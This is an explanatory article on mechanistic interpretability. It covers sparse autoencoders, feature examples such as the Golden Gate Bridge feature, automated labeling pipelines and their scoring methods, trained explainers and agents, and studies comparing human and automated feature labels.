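# Dividing interpretability work between automated feature extraction and human labeling

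## What is extracted, what is labeled, and four ways to share the work

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers take a trained network apart, describe the pieces and test the descriptions. For large language models, software now does most of the extraction and produces far more pieces than people can read. People name the pieces, check the names and decide which pieces deserve attention, often with help from another language model. How much of this work people should keep depends partly on what the software produces.

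### Why neurons make poor units

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number.

A single neuron, the obvious unit to study, outputs one number but often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Someone labeling this neuron could only list these things, and a reader could not tell from the list which one the neuron was responding to in a given sentence.

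The usual explanation is superposition. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks on artificial data and showed that such networks can store more features than they have dimensions, provided each feature is rarely active. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with three features in two dimensions, their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength $t$, the readings along the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and setting negative readings to zero recovers the features' strengths exactly. If all three are active at equal strength, they cancel and the activation is zero, the same as if none were active. The scheme works as long as features are seldom active together.

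A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. In either case, the remedy is to look for directions instead of labeling neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

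A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that estimates those directions from activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all zero. Its decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, to get back something close to the original vector. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, the two steps are

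$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_F d_F$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector for one token and $F$ is the number of features in the dictionary. The vector $e_i$ holds the encoder weights for feature $i$, and $b_i$ is an offset that acts as a threshold. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree $f_i$. The vector $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c$ is a constant vector, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make this loss small:

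$$L = \mathrm{mean}\Big( \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\big(f_1\|d_1\| + f_2\|d_2\| + \dots + f_F\|d_F\|\big) \Big)$$

The mean runs over the tokens of the training text, and double bars denote a vector's length. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with total feature activation and so trains the SAE to use few features for each token. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error, and the researchers chose 5. The penalty includes the length of the direction, $\|d_i\|$, because otherwise halving every activation and doubling every direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

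A feature is one of these learned directions, active on some inputs and not on others. Some papers call it a "latent". A feature is dead if it never activates on a large sample of text, in this case ten million tokens, and live otherwise. No term in the loss refers to meaning, so training produces a numbered list of unnamed directions.

The list of extracted features is also neither complete nor fixed, and labeling cannot recover what extraction leaves out. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about one, four and 34 million features, and a single San Francisco feature in the smallest became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, yet the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Dictionaries also miss some of a model's computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues,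 2025) cites a test on GPT-4 in which researchers replaced real activations with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature dictionary. The model's predictions fell to the level of one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### One feature, from activating texts to steering

Feature 31164353 in the largest of the three dictionaries has become the standard example. Templeton and colleagues looked at the texts on which it was most active. One was about a park next to the Golden Gate Bridge, another about guards on the bridge, and another about getting there before sunset. From these texts, it was easy to label the feature as descriptions of or references to the Golden Gate Bridge. A label is a short description in ordinary language, which many papers call an "explanation".

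This label was still a guess based on the feature's strongest activations. The researchers next tested specificity, or whether the text is about the bridge when the feature is active. They drew about 1,000 activations at all strengths and had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, grade each from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations were almost all on text about the bridge, while weak ones shifted toward text about other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges.

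It is harder to test the reverse, whether the feature activates whenever a text is about the bridge. The researchers had no unbiased way to generate such texts, so they only spot-checked the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. On every example, this feature had a higher average activation than any other feature.

The next step was steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's activation while the model runs to see how its output changes. With the feature held at ten times its highest observed value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This adds to the evidence for the label because the label came from texts where the feature was active, while the intervention took place where it was inactive. But ten times the maximum is far outside the range seen in the sampled text, so the test shows the direction of the feature's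 influence but not how much it affects the output at ordinary strength.

The bridge feature is an easy case, chosen because its interpretation was straightforward. Another feature in the same model took more effort to interpret. Templeton and colleagues eventually described it as representing "a broad variety of errors in code". Their first example, a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a few lines of Python, would also have fit a typo detector. They then found that the feature was active on the same misspelling in C and Scheme but not in English prose, and that it was active on division by zero. Reading more examples, they found array overflows and false assertions. Steering was consistent with their description. When they raised the feature, the model produced an error message for correct code, and when they pushed it far below zero, the model gave the answer that buggy code would have given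 without the bug.

### From features to circuits

A feature is a fragment of a computation, and a circuit is a set of features and the connections among them that together carry out a computation. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence to finish about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. To reach the answer, Sacramento, the model has to connect the player to the state and the state to its capital. The researchers switched off active features one at a time (ablation) and measured how much each deletion weakened the answer. The five features with the largest effects were those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

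Reading the most active features would have missed most of these. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th. Attribution, which estimates causal effect with less computation than ablation, multiplies a feature's activation by the sensitivity of the model's answer to a small change along that feature's direction. Eight of the top ten features by attribution were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active features.

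The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked. It also shows the parts of a circuit more than how they connect, since all the features are in one layer and the experiment measured their effect on the answer, not on each other. Later work also maps the connections in an attribution graph, a diagram computed for one prompt that shows which features influenced which others and which influenced the output.

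### Three tasks inside "labeling"

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposition, description and validation. An SAE does the decomposition. People usually use "labeling" to mean both description and validation, and often a further task.

*Naming* is writing the feature's description. The namer may be a person or a language model, which researchers call the explainer. A name can describe what activates the feature or how the feature affects the output, and Sharkey and colleagues would prefer both. Output features are those better described by what they make the model output next, and the texts that activate them can be a poor guide to naming them.

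*Checking* is testing whether the label is true. Grading the bridge feature was a check, and so was the English-prose test that ruled out "typo detector". A scorer is a language model that checks a label by using it to predict where the feature will be active.

*Judging* is deciding whether the feature matters. Checking cannot settle this, because a label can describe a feature's activating texts perfectly even when the network makes no use of the feature. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. At the lowest, some trace of the feature is present in the activations. At the fifth, intervening on the feature changes behavior through the claimed pathway, and at the sixth, the account correctly predicts cases it was not fitted to.

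Whether a feature matters also depends on the question. The California feature mattered for the question about the capital, but it had little effect when Templeton and colleagues asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. A feature's name can be written and checked once, but its importance has to be judged again for each new question. Even when all the names are right, interpreting the features can be hard. When the researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet about itself, features for ghosts and for AI as a threat to humanity were among the most active. They warned against reading malice into this, since a model might use the threat feature merely to explain that it is harmless.

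### Four arrangements

The three tasks can fall to people or machines in many combinations. Four cover most of what researchers do or propose.

| Arrangement | Naming | Checking | Judging what matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | People, for every feature | People | People |
| B | A language model, for every feature | People, on samples | People |
| C | People, for top-ranked features only | People | A ranking rule first, then people |
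| D | Automated systems | Automated systems | Automated systems, with people reviewing the conclusions |

**In Arrangement A, people label everything.** The field began this way, and the arrangement still serves as a reference point for the others. It does not scale to large numbers of features. According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), studies that inspect features by hand typically cover around a hundred, while common SAEs have 16,384 to 262,144.

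**Arrangement B: a language model labels and people check samples.** *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for finding kinds of text on which two language models differ in performance, is a small example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided whether the words grouped under a feature belonged together, wrote a label, and in a second round kept, replaced or rejected it. The researchers then rewrote labels that were slightly off and threw out features that no label fitted. To limit the human work, Kim and colleagues have experts judge only a small set of features, for instance as well explained or as active on texts with no common pattern, and use a classifier to extend those verdicts to the rest. They tried this with three experts on 16,384 features. The method assumes that features with similar profiles deserve the same verdict.

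**In arrangement C, software ranks features without using labels, and people name only the top ones.** Attribution in the Kobe Bryant example ranks features this way, using only activations and gradients. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a simpler ranking to compare collections of text. They counted how often each feature was active in each collection, ranked features by the difference, and had a language model write new labels for the top 200 of 65,536 features. Their procedure follows the same order as arrangement C, but a language model does the naming instead of people. The ranking rule is the weak point of this arrangement, because nobody looks at the features it ranks low.

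**Arrangement D: automated systems label and investigate, and people review the conclusions.** Kim and colleagues describe recent systems that propose a label, test it and revise it over several rounds. They object that a language model still makes the final judgment, and its errors may go unnoticed. Whether human reviewers would catch these errors depends on how much of the underlying evidence they see.

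Actual projects mix these arrangements. Templeton and colleagues searched for features with targeted prompts and with attribution, as in arrangement C, but they had automated labels throughout and found that these made the search much more effective. They likened the labels to variable names in a program.

There are two reasons to split the work, and they favor different arrangements. The first is scale, since people cannot read millions of features. This favors B and D, where a language model names the features. The second is to keep knowledge of people out of the automated part. Kumar and Garrabrant argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that human judgment is a more independent check on a system that does not model humans. This reason favors A and C, where human concepts enter only when a person writes the label, over B and D, whose language model has learned a great deal about people from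 their writing.

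## How automated labels are written and scored

Automated labeling of language models largely derives from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI project in which GPT-4 labeled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. For each neuron, GPT-4 wrote a label from texts on which the neuron was active. A second copy of GPT-4 then used only that label to predict the neuron's activity on further text, and the label's score was how well the predictions matched the neuron's actual activity. OpenAI reported scores of at least 0.8 for over 1,000 neurons, but acknowledged that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly.

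Because so many neurons are polysemantic, later researchers applied the same procedure to SAE features instead. The usual reference point is now the version from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) described it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* and released it as an open-source library called Delphi.

### From activations to a label

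The pipeline starts by running the model and its SAE over a large body of text and recording where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens of web text, cut into pieces of 256 tokens. The choice of text limits which features can get a label. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, 15% of the features never activated on this sample. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never did, so a feature that seems dead on one sample may activate on another.

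The next step is to choose examples for the explainer. Delphi shows it 40 per feature, each 32 tokens long, so features that depend on longer stretches of text tend to get poor labels. Bills and colleagues had used the texts with the highest activations. Paulo and colleagues compared this with sampling from the whole activation range. For one feature, the explainer used the top examples to write a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range also included "buff" and "Buffy", and the label that covered them scored 0.93 on detection (explained below), against 0.74 for the narrower one.

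A wider sample can also produce a worse label. For a feature that responds to descriptions of food, often leftovers, the explainer missed the pattern when given the wider sample. It wrote a label about prepositions, articles and possession, which scored 0.54, while the label from the top examples scored 0.89. Over several hundred features, though, labels from the wider sample scored slightly higher, with a median detection score of 0.74 against 0.72.

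The explainer's input also has to show which tokens activate the feature. Bills and colleagues listed every token with its activation beside it, one per line. Delphi leaves the text whole, puts double angle brackets around the active tokens and gives their activation strengths afterwards. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried both styles in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* and got lower scores from the list, probably because the numbers break up the text.

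Delphi's prompt asks for a short description of what the examples have in common, without a list of alternatives. It includes a few solved cases. In one, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the answer describes common idioms in positive text. Asking the explainer to reason step by step made almost no difference for Paulo and colleagues and lowered scores for Choi and colleagues. Showing more than 40 examples didn't help either.

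Finally, the pipeline scores the label on other texts. Paulo and colleagues used 100 texts that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not.

### Two wrong labels for one feature

Detection is the simplest score to follow. The scorer receives the label and five texts in random order, and marks each text 1 if it predicts the feature is active there and 0 if not. The detection score is the share of correct answers. In the 131,000-feature dictionary, the median score was 0.74, while labels assigned to features at random scored 0.51.

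This treats a label as a classifier, and a classifier can fail in two ways. Precision is the share of texts it picks out that really activate the feature. Recall is the share of activating texts that it picks out. An earlier write-up by EleutherAI illustrates both failures with a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". (The credits in Bills and colleagues' paper name Leo Gao as the discoverer of a "don't stop" neuron and as the first to notice that the labels were too broad.) The label 'the word "stop"' is too broad for this feature, and '"stop" after "don't"' is too narrow. Here are ten texts, invented for this example, with the answers of a scorer that applies each label perfectly:

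| Invented text | Feature active | Broad label | Narrow label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop on my account. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| I don't stop for lunch. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The rain won't stop before noon. | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| He won't stop humming. | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The bus stop is across the road. | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| We had to stop at the border. | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trains stop here on Sundays. | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| I don't know her address. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
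| The soup needs more salt. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prices rose again in March. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The broad label picks out seven texts, four of them correctly, and misses none:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{4}{7} \approx 0.57, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{4}{4} = 1$$

The narrow label picks out two texts, both correctly, but misses the two with "won't":

$$\text{precision} = \frac{2}{2} = 1, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{2}{4} = 0.5$$

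EleutherAI's write-up reports balanced accuracy, which averages the share of active texts and the share of inactive texts that the scorer gets right. The broad label scores $(1 + 3/6)/2 = 0.75$ and the narrow label scores $(0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75$, so nobody could tell from balanced accuracy alone whether to narrow or broaden the label.

Real detection tests draw the inactive texts at random, which favors labels that are too broad. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of text, so a random sample would rarely include the bus stop, the border or the Sunday trains. If three unrelated sentences replace those texts, the broad label scores 1, while the narrow label stays at 0.75.

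EleutherAI and Paulo et al. both suggest getting harder inactive texts from those that activate features with similar directions. But two similar features can be active on the same text, so some of these texts may not be inactive for the feature being scored. EleutherAI's attempt didn't fully account for this, and its results appear only in the appendix.

### What the other scores can catch

Researchers have several alternatives to detection. They differ in what the scorer receives and what it has to produce.

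| Score | The scorer receives | The scorer produces | The number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Label and a text | An activation from 0 to 10 for each token | Correlation with the real activations |
| Detection | Label and five texts | Active or not, for each text | Share correct |
| Fuzzing | Label and five texts with marked tokens, some marked wrongly | Whether the marks are right | Share correct |
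| Generation | Label only | New texts that should activate the feature | Share that do |
| Surprisal | A text, with the label and with a dummy label | The probability of the text in each case | How well the difference separates active from inactive texts |
| Embedding | Label and texts, each as a vector | Similarity of label and text | How well similarity separates active from inactive texts |
| Intervention | Text written with and without steering | The probability of the label given each text | Average rise in log probability under steering |

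Simulation is the original score, from Bills and colleagues. In the usual version, the scorer assigns a probability $p_t(k)$ to each whole number $k$ from 0 to 10 at token $t$, and the predicted activation is the average

$$s_t = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k\, p_t(k)$$

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions $s_t$ and the real activations $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(s, a)}{\sigma_s\,\sigma_a}$$

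The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no linear relation. Because a feature is inactive on nearly all text, researchers usually test on a mix of the texts that activate it most and a few random ones. The broad "stop" label scores well on this mix because it is right about every "stop" in the top texts, and the random texts rarely contain the word. This is why EleutherAI criticizes simulation for favoring recall. Simulation also takes much more compute than detection.

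Fuzzing tests whether the label picks out the right tokens, while detection tests whether it picks out the right texts. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. Its label described verbs that link a subject to additional information, and typical active tokens were "is" and "is needed". The scorer could match these words to the label when they were marked, but the label was little help with unmarked sentences because so many contain such a verb. But fuzzing wouldn't expose the broad "stop" label either, because that label is enough to distinguish the correct marks, which fall on "stop", from the wrong ones, which fall on random other words.

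Generation scoring catches the label that is too broad. A model given only the label 'the word "stop"' will write about bus stops and stopping the car, and the feature will not activate. The narrow label still gets a perfect score, because every sentence written from it contains "don't stop". Detection on random text catches the narrow label but misses the broad one, which is a good reason to use both methods. When EleutherAI tried generation scoring on 300 labels, with ten new texts for each, a significant fraction of the labels failed to produce activating sentences. EleutherAI could not tell how often the fault lay with the label and how often with the model that wrote the sentences.

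An earlier system, SASC, used a graded version of the same idea. In their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe its score as the difference in a unit's average activation between texts written from the label and unrelated texts, measured in standard deviations. SASC's designers also tested it on artificial units whose correct labels they knew, and it recovered 88% of those labels. Atkinson and Feucht suspect this figure is inflated because the system drew its examples from the same dataset that defined the units.

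The surprisal score depends on how much a label $z$ helps a language model predict a text $x$, compared with the dummy label $z_0$, "Various unrelated sentences":

$$V(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$$

If the label is good, $V$ should be higher for active texts than for inactive ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen active text has a higher $V$ than a randomly chosen inactive one, so guessing would score 0.5. Embedding scores use the same calculation, with the similarity between two vectors in place of $V$, and take the least compute of any scoring method.

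Different scoring methods can rank the same labels differently. Paulo and colleagues compared scores on 800 labels and found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, 0.44 between detection and simulation, and 0.15 between surprisal and simulation. They recommend using more than one score and looking at the cases where scores conflict.

All of the scores so far ask whether a label predicts activity. Bills and colleagues also had a causal test, ablation scoring, in which they replaced the neuron's real activations with the ones predicted from the label and measured how much the model's output changed. In the notation of Atkinson and Feucht,

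$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output on text $x$, $s(x)$ gives the predicted activations for neuron $n$, and $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation. AvgJSD measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are, averaged over the text. The score is 1 if the predicted activations leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the average. The calculation took a lot of computing power, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. However, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates and little causal effect even for GPT-4's most confident labels.

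### Labels for what a feature does

EleutherAI's explainer identified only function words and punctuation when it was given just the activating texts for one output feature in a small model. When it was also given the tokens that the feature makes more likely, it identified "her", "she" and "herself". The correct label is that the feature promotes gendered pronouns. Ordinary detection is a poor test of that label, because the scorer would have to predict from each text whether the model is about to produce such a pronoun.

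Intervention scoring is meant for output features like this one. Paulo and colleagues took 30 texts for each feature and cut each one off at the first token where the feature was active. The model then continued the text for up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature turned up. The scorer read each continuation, followed by a sentence beginning "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and gave the probability that the label came next. The score is

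$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i \sim G_I(x)}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

where $z$ is the label, $G_I(x)$ stands for the continuations of text $x$ with the intervention and $G(x)$ for those without it. A brutal intervention can make any feature look clear, for instance by forcing the model to repeat one word. Scores are therefore only comparable at equal strength, which the researchers measured by how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

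Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so at least some features that look uninterpretable from their inputs have easily described effects. One of them, with a detection score of only 0.6, makes the model produce words associated with reputation.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, turned this observation into two cheap ways of writing labels. Vocabulary projection needs no text at all. It multiplies the feature's direction $v_f$, after a normalization step, by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to convert its last activations into scores for every token in its vocabulary:

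$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

In one method, the explainer writes a label from the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. The other method, token change, runs the model on 32 short random texts with the feature turned up and records which tokens' scores change most.

The researchers used two tests to compare these labels with ordinary ones. In the input test, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, a judge model received three sets of texts, one written with this feature turned up and two with other features turned up, and had to pick the set that matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

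Labels written from activating texts did better on the input test, and labels written from outputs did better on the output test, often by wide margins (up to 15 to 30 points). Combining all three kinds of evidence beat any single kind on both tests in most cases, by 6 to 10 points for features of Gemma 2 2B. One example feature suggests why. It is active mainly on competitive business texts and promotes the concept of war, so it is useful in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", and a label that described only its inputs or only its outputs would be misleading. The researchers compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features and found them similar in 41 cases. The labels described complementary aspects of the feature in 23 cases, the output label was more general in another 23, and the researchers saw no clear relation in the other 13.

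Output labels can also help find texts that activate features listed as dead. This worked for 62% of the dead features tested in the model's main stream of activations, but only 9% in its MLP layers (the layers that contain its neurons). These results are thin evidence that the features matter in normal use, because most of the successful prompts consisted of a beginning-of-text marker and one token. Ordinary sentences written from the labels accounted for only 12% of the successes. Output labels can also only describe what the model's vocabulary can express, so a feature that tracks position in a text would be hard to label this way.

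### Explainers trained for the task

In Delphi, the explainer is a general-purpose model that follows a prompt. Choi and colleagues, at the research organization Transluce, trained an explainer specifically for labeling. To produce the training data, they sampled many labels for each neuron, scored them all by simulation and kept the best. Scores for the same neuron can vary widely. For one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a label about technical terms scored 0.01, and one about word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

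Scoring dozens of labels per neuron with a large prompted model would have been too slow, so the researchers trained a smaller model to predict activations directly from a label and a text. They generated 50 labels each for 2,000 neurons, in both the positive and negative direction, and trained GPT-4o mini to write the highest-scoring label on the first attempt. The trained explainer did as well with 50 samples as the untrained one would with 150. The researchers used it to label all 458,752 neurons in the studied model's MLP layers, taking the best of 25 labels for each.

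On a sample of 100 neurons, the labels averaged 0.61 with the trained scorer and 0.38 with a general-purpose one. Some gap is expected because training makes a scorer better at its task. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a trained scorer may also pick up links between labels and activations that a person reading the label would never see. If so, choosing the highest-scoring label could favor labels that are useful to the scorer but not to people.

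Other trained explainers work from the model's internals instead of from texts. One argument for this comes from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), which found that a model trained to describe its own features does so better than other models do, even more capable ones. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, go further and drop the activating texts altogether. They add the feature's direction to the activations of a language model while it reads a fixed prompt asking for an explanation:

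$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{v}_f$$

In this formula, $h$ is the original activation at one token, $\hat{v}_f$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activations at that point, and $\alpha$ sets the strength, normally 0.2. Training changes only the layers after the injection and uses existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. After training, labeling a new feature requires no search through text.

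The best version, built on a 27-billion-parameter model, agreed with the Neuronpedia label for 52% of a broad sample of features it had not seen in training. Without training, agreement was under 2%. Agreement fell to 27% for a dictionary from a late layer of the same model, and some versions built on a one-billion-parameter model stayed below 10%. A language model had filtered the test features for clear patterns and good labels, so agreement on an arbitrary feature would probably be lower.

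Agreement with an older label is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because the older label may itself be wrong or imprecise. For one feature, Neuronpedia has "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new explainer wrote "forever", which was always the most active token. Because Neuronpedia's labels came from activating texts, the trained explainer can also inherit their mistakes. A similar system from the same year, SAEExplainer, adds further training on pairs of better and worse labels. Meng and colleagues could not compare the two systems directly, partly because the other team had not released its trained models.

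### Agents that test their own labels

In all of these designs, the explainer writes a label from fixed evidence, whereas an agent can request more. Bills and colleagues tried a simple form of this. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its own label, then revised the label after the neuron's activations showed which counterexamples were real. The revised labels scored higher.

MAIA, a 2024 system for studying models that process images, runs experiments in a loop. Atkinson and Feucht describe its agent as a vision-language model that starts with a question, such as what a given neuron responds to. The agent can retrieve the images that activate the neuron most, generate new images from a description, edit existing ones and keep a log of its experiments. It uses the activations from each experiment to choose the next one.

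The same paper reports a test of MAIA on a dog breed classifier whose training pictures tend to show each breed against a particular background. MAIA picked out neurons that responded to a breed whatever the background, and a simple classifier built on those neurons outperformed one built on all the neurons. For artificial neurons with known functions, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's labels to those of an earlier system that wrote each label in a single step.

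An agent labeling text features can write its own hard test cases. With the "stop" feature, it could try a sentence about a bus stop, see no activation and narrow the label. Random sampling tends to leave out such tests. According to Meng and colleagues, the 2026 system SAGE applies this cycle of proposing, testing and revising to SAE features. Each feature then needs many model calls instead of one or two. EleutherAI suggests running the low-compute pipeline on every feature and using agents only where low-compute methods disagree.

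### From activations straight to text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more radical design that has no features to label. It trains two language models as a pair. The verbalizer turns an activation into a written description, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that make a close reconstruction possible. The design has the same basic structure as an SAE, but it uses a passage of text where the SAE uses a list of feature activations.

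People don't write example answers for the verbalizer, so it can mention concepts that the researchers did not think to look for. A feature's label can be reused, but the verbalizer's output describes everything it found in one activation, at one point in one text, so each activation needs a new description.

Training also rewards only reconstruction, and a text can pick out the right activation without explaining it, an objection raised in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). The most obvious problem is false details. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions make verifiably false claims about the text the model was reading, and that further training does not make this less common. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that as training continued, the descriptions became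 more useful for predicting the model's behavior but also gained more unsupported details.

Chen's remedy changes the reward. The second model estimates the range of activations that would fit the description, instead of reconstructing a single one, and the verbalizer's reward depends on how likely the real activation is within that range. On three families of open models, this kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims, using extensions that include combining several layers and positions. They also tracked how well the descriptions worked in auditing tasks, such as noticing that a misleading hint had swayed a model. Every measure improved early in training, but long training worsened the results on some auditing tasks.

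## Human and automated labels compared

In the first direct comparison of human and automated labels, people did better. In a 2023 project on GPT-2 XL, Bills and colleagues had contractors write neuron labels as a baseline for GPT-4's, and contractors also evaluated labels. OpenAI reported in its announcement that "even GPT-4 gives worse explanations than humans", but it gave no scores for the contractors there, so the announcement doesn't show how large the gap was.

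According to Atkinson and Feucht, people were also better than models at scoring labels by predicting activations from them, though larger models did better than smaller ones. The researchers worried that a label might help the scorer through cues that no person could read. To test this, they checked which labels people preferred and found that people preferred the ones with higher scores.

These results concern a 2023 model and neurons, many of which have no good short label. Two other comparisons from the same period slightly favored automated labels instead. SASC's labels for features of BERT, an older language model, outscored human ones, but GPT-3 wrote both SASC's labels and the texts that tested them. In the MAIA project on image models, people received the same instructions and tools as the MAIA agent. Judges comparing labels for artificial neurons marginally preferred MAIA's to the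 human ones.

EleutherAI made the first such comparison for SAE features in 2024, on a dictionary of about 132,000 features for GPT-2. Language models labeled 350 features, and one of the researchers, Gonçalo Paulo, labeled 35. EleutherAI concluded that the two kinds of label were similar, though the human scores had wide error bars because they came from one labeler and 35 features. The researchers added that people don't always write labels with detection and fuzzing scores in mind, and that labels people find good might need a different score, a problem that a later study encountered.

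### Nineteen faults in fifty labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne carried out that study in a mentored research program and posted it in 2026. They began with the first 50 features of a 16,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Delphi produced the labels, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer.

The researchers graded each label on five criteria. It had to cover most of the feature's activations, be no longer than two short sentences, hold up against edge cases meant to disprove it, have clear boundaries, and include any clear effect the feature had on the model's output. They counted a label as faulty if it failed any of these, and 19 of the 50 labels (38%) were faulty.

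| Fault | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that left out a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Output feature described only by its inputs | 7 | A feature that anticipates words related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature active on tokens ending in "u" |
| Hard to read | 3 | 89 words listing days and time ranges, for "temporal information in formal event announcements" |

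The 38% depends heavily on the standard used. Only two labels were plainly false, and three were true but unwieldy. Most of the others would be good enough for a rough guide to a dictionary, but not for steering the model with a feature. The sample is also small, so even if the first 50 features are as representative as a random draw, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 52%. The researchers also set the criteria they applied.

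The output features are the most worrying group, because more examples or a more careful prompt would not fix their labels. Delphi does not use the tokens a feature promotes, so it cannot detect that a feature is about the next word. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are of this kind, and they consider all the automated labels for these features wrong. That may be too harsh, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that input and output labels often describe complementary aspects of one feature. In those cases, a label that covers only the inputs is incomplete rather than false.

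### Experts, an agent and Delphi on 27 features

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to avoid these faults. It could look at examples from the whole activation range, see which tokens a feature promotes, steer the model, and write its own test sentences. For a feature about recorded evidence, for example, it wrote sentences about music videos to test whether the word "video" alone activated the feature.

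They also asked interpretability researchers to label features on Neuronpedia, where they could test prompts and steer the model. These experts wrote their labels to meet the five criteria. On the 27 features that had labels from all three sources, the average scores were:

| Score | Experts' labels | Agent's labels | Delphi's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
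| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Number of features with the best score | 1 | 13 | 13 |

(The summary at the top of the post gives a gap of 58% against 82% and 84%, but this sets the experts' detection score against the other two averages.)

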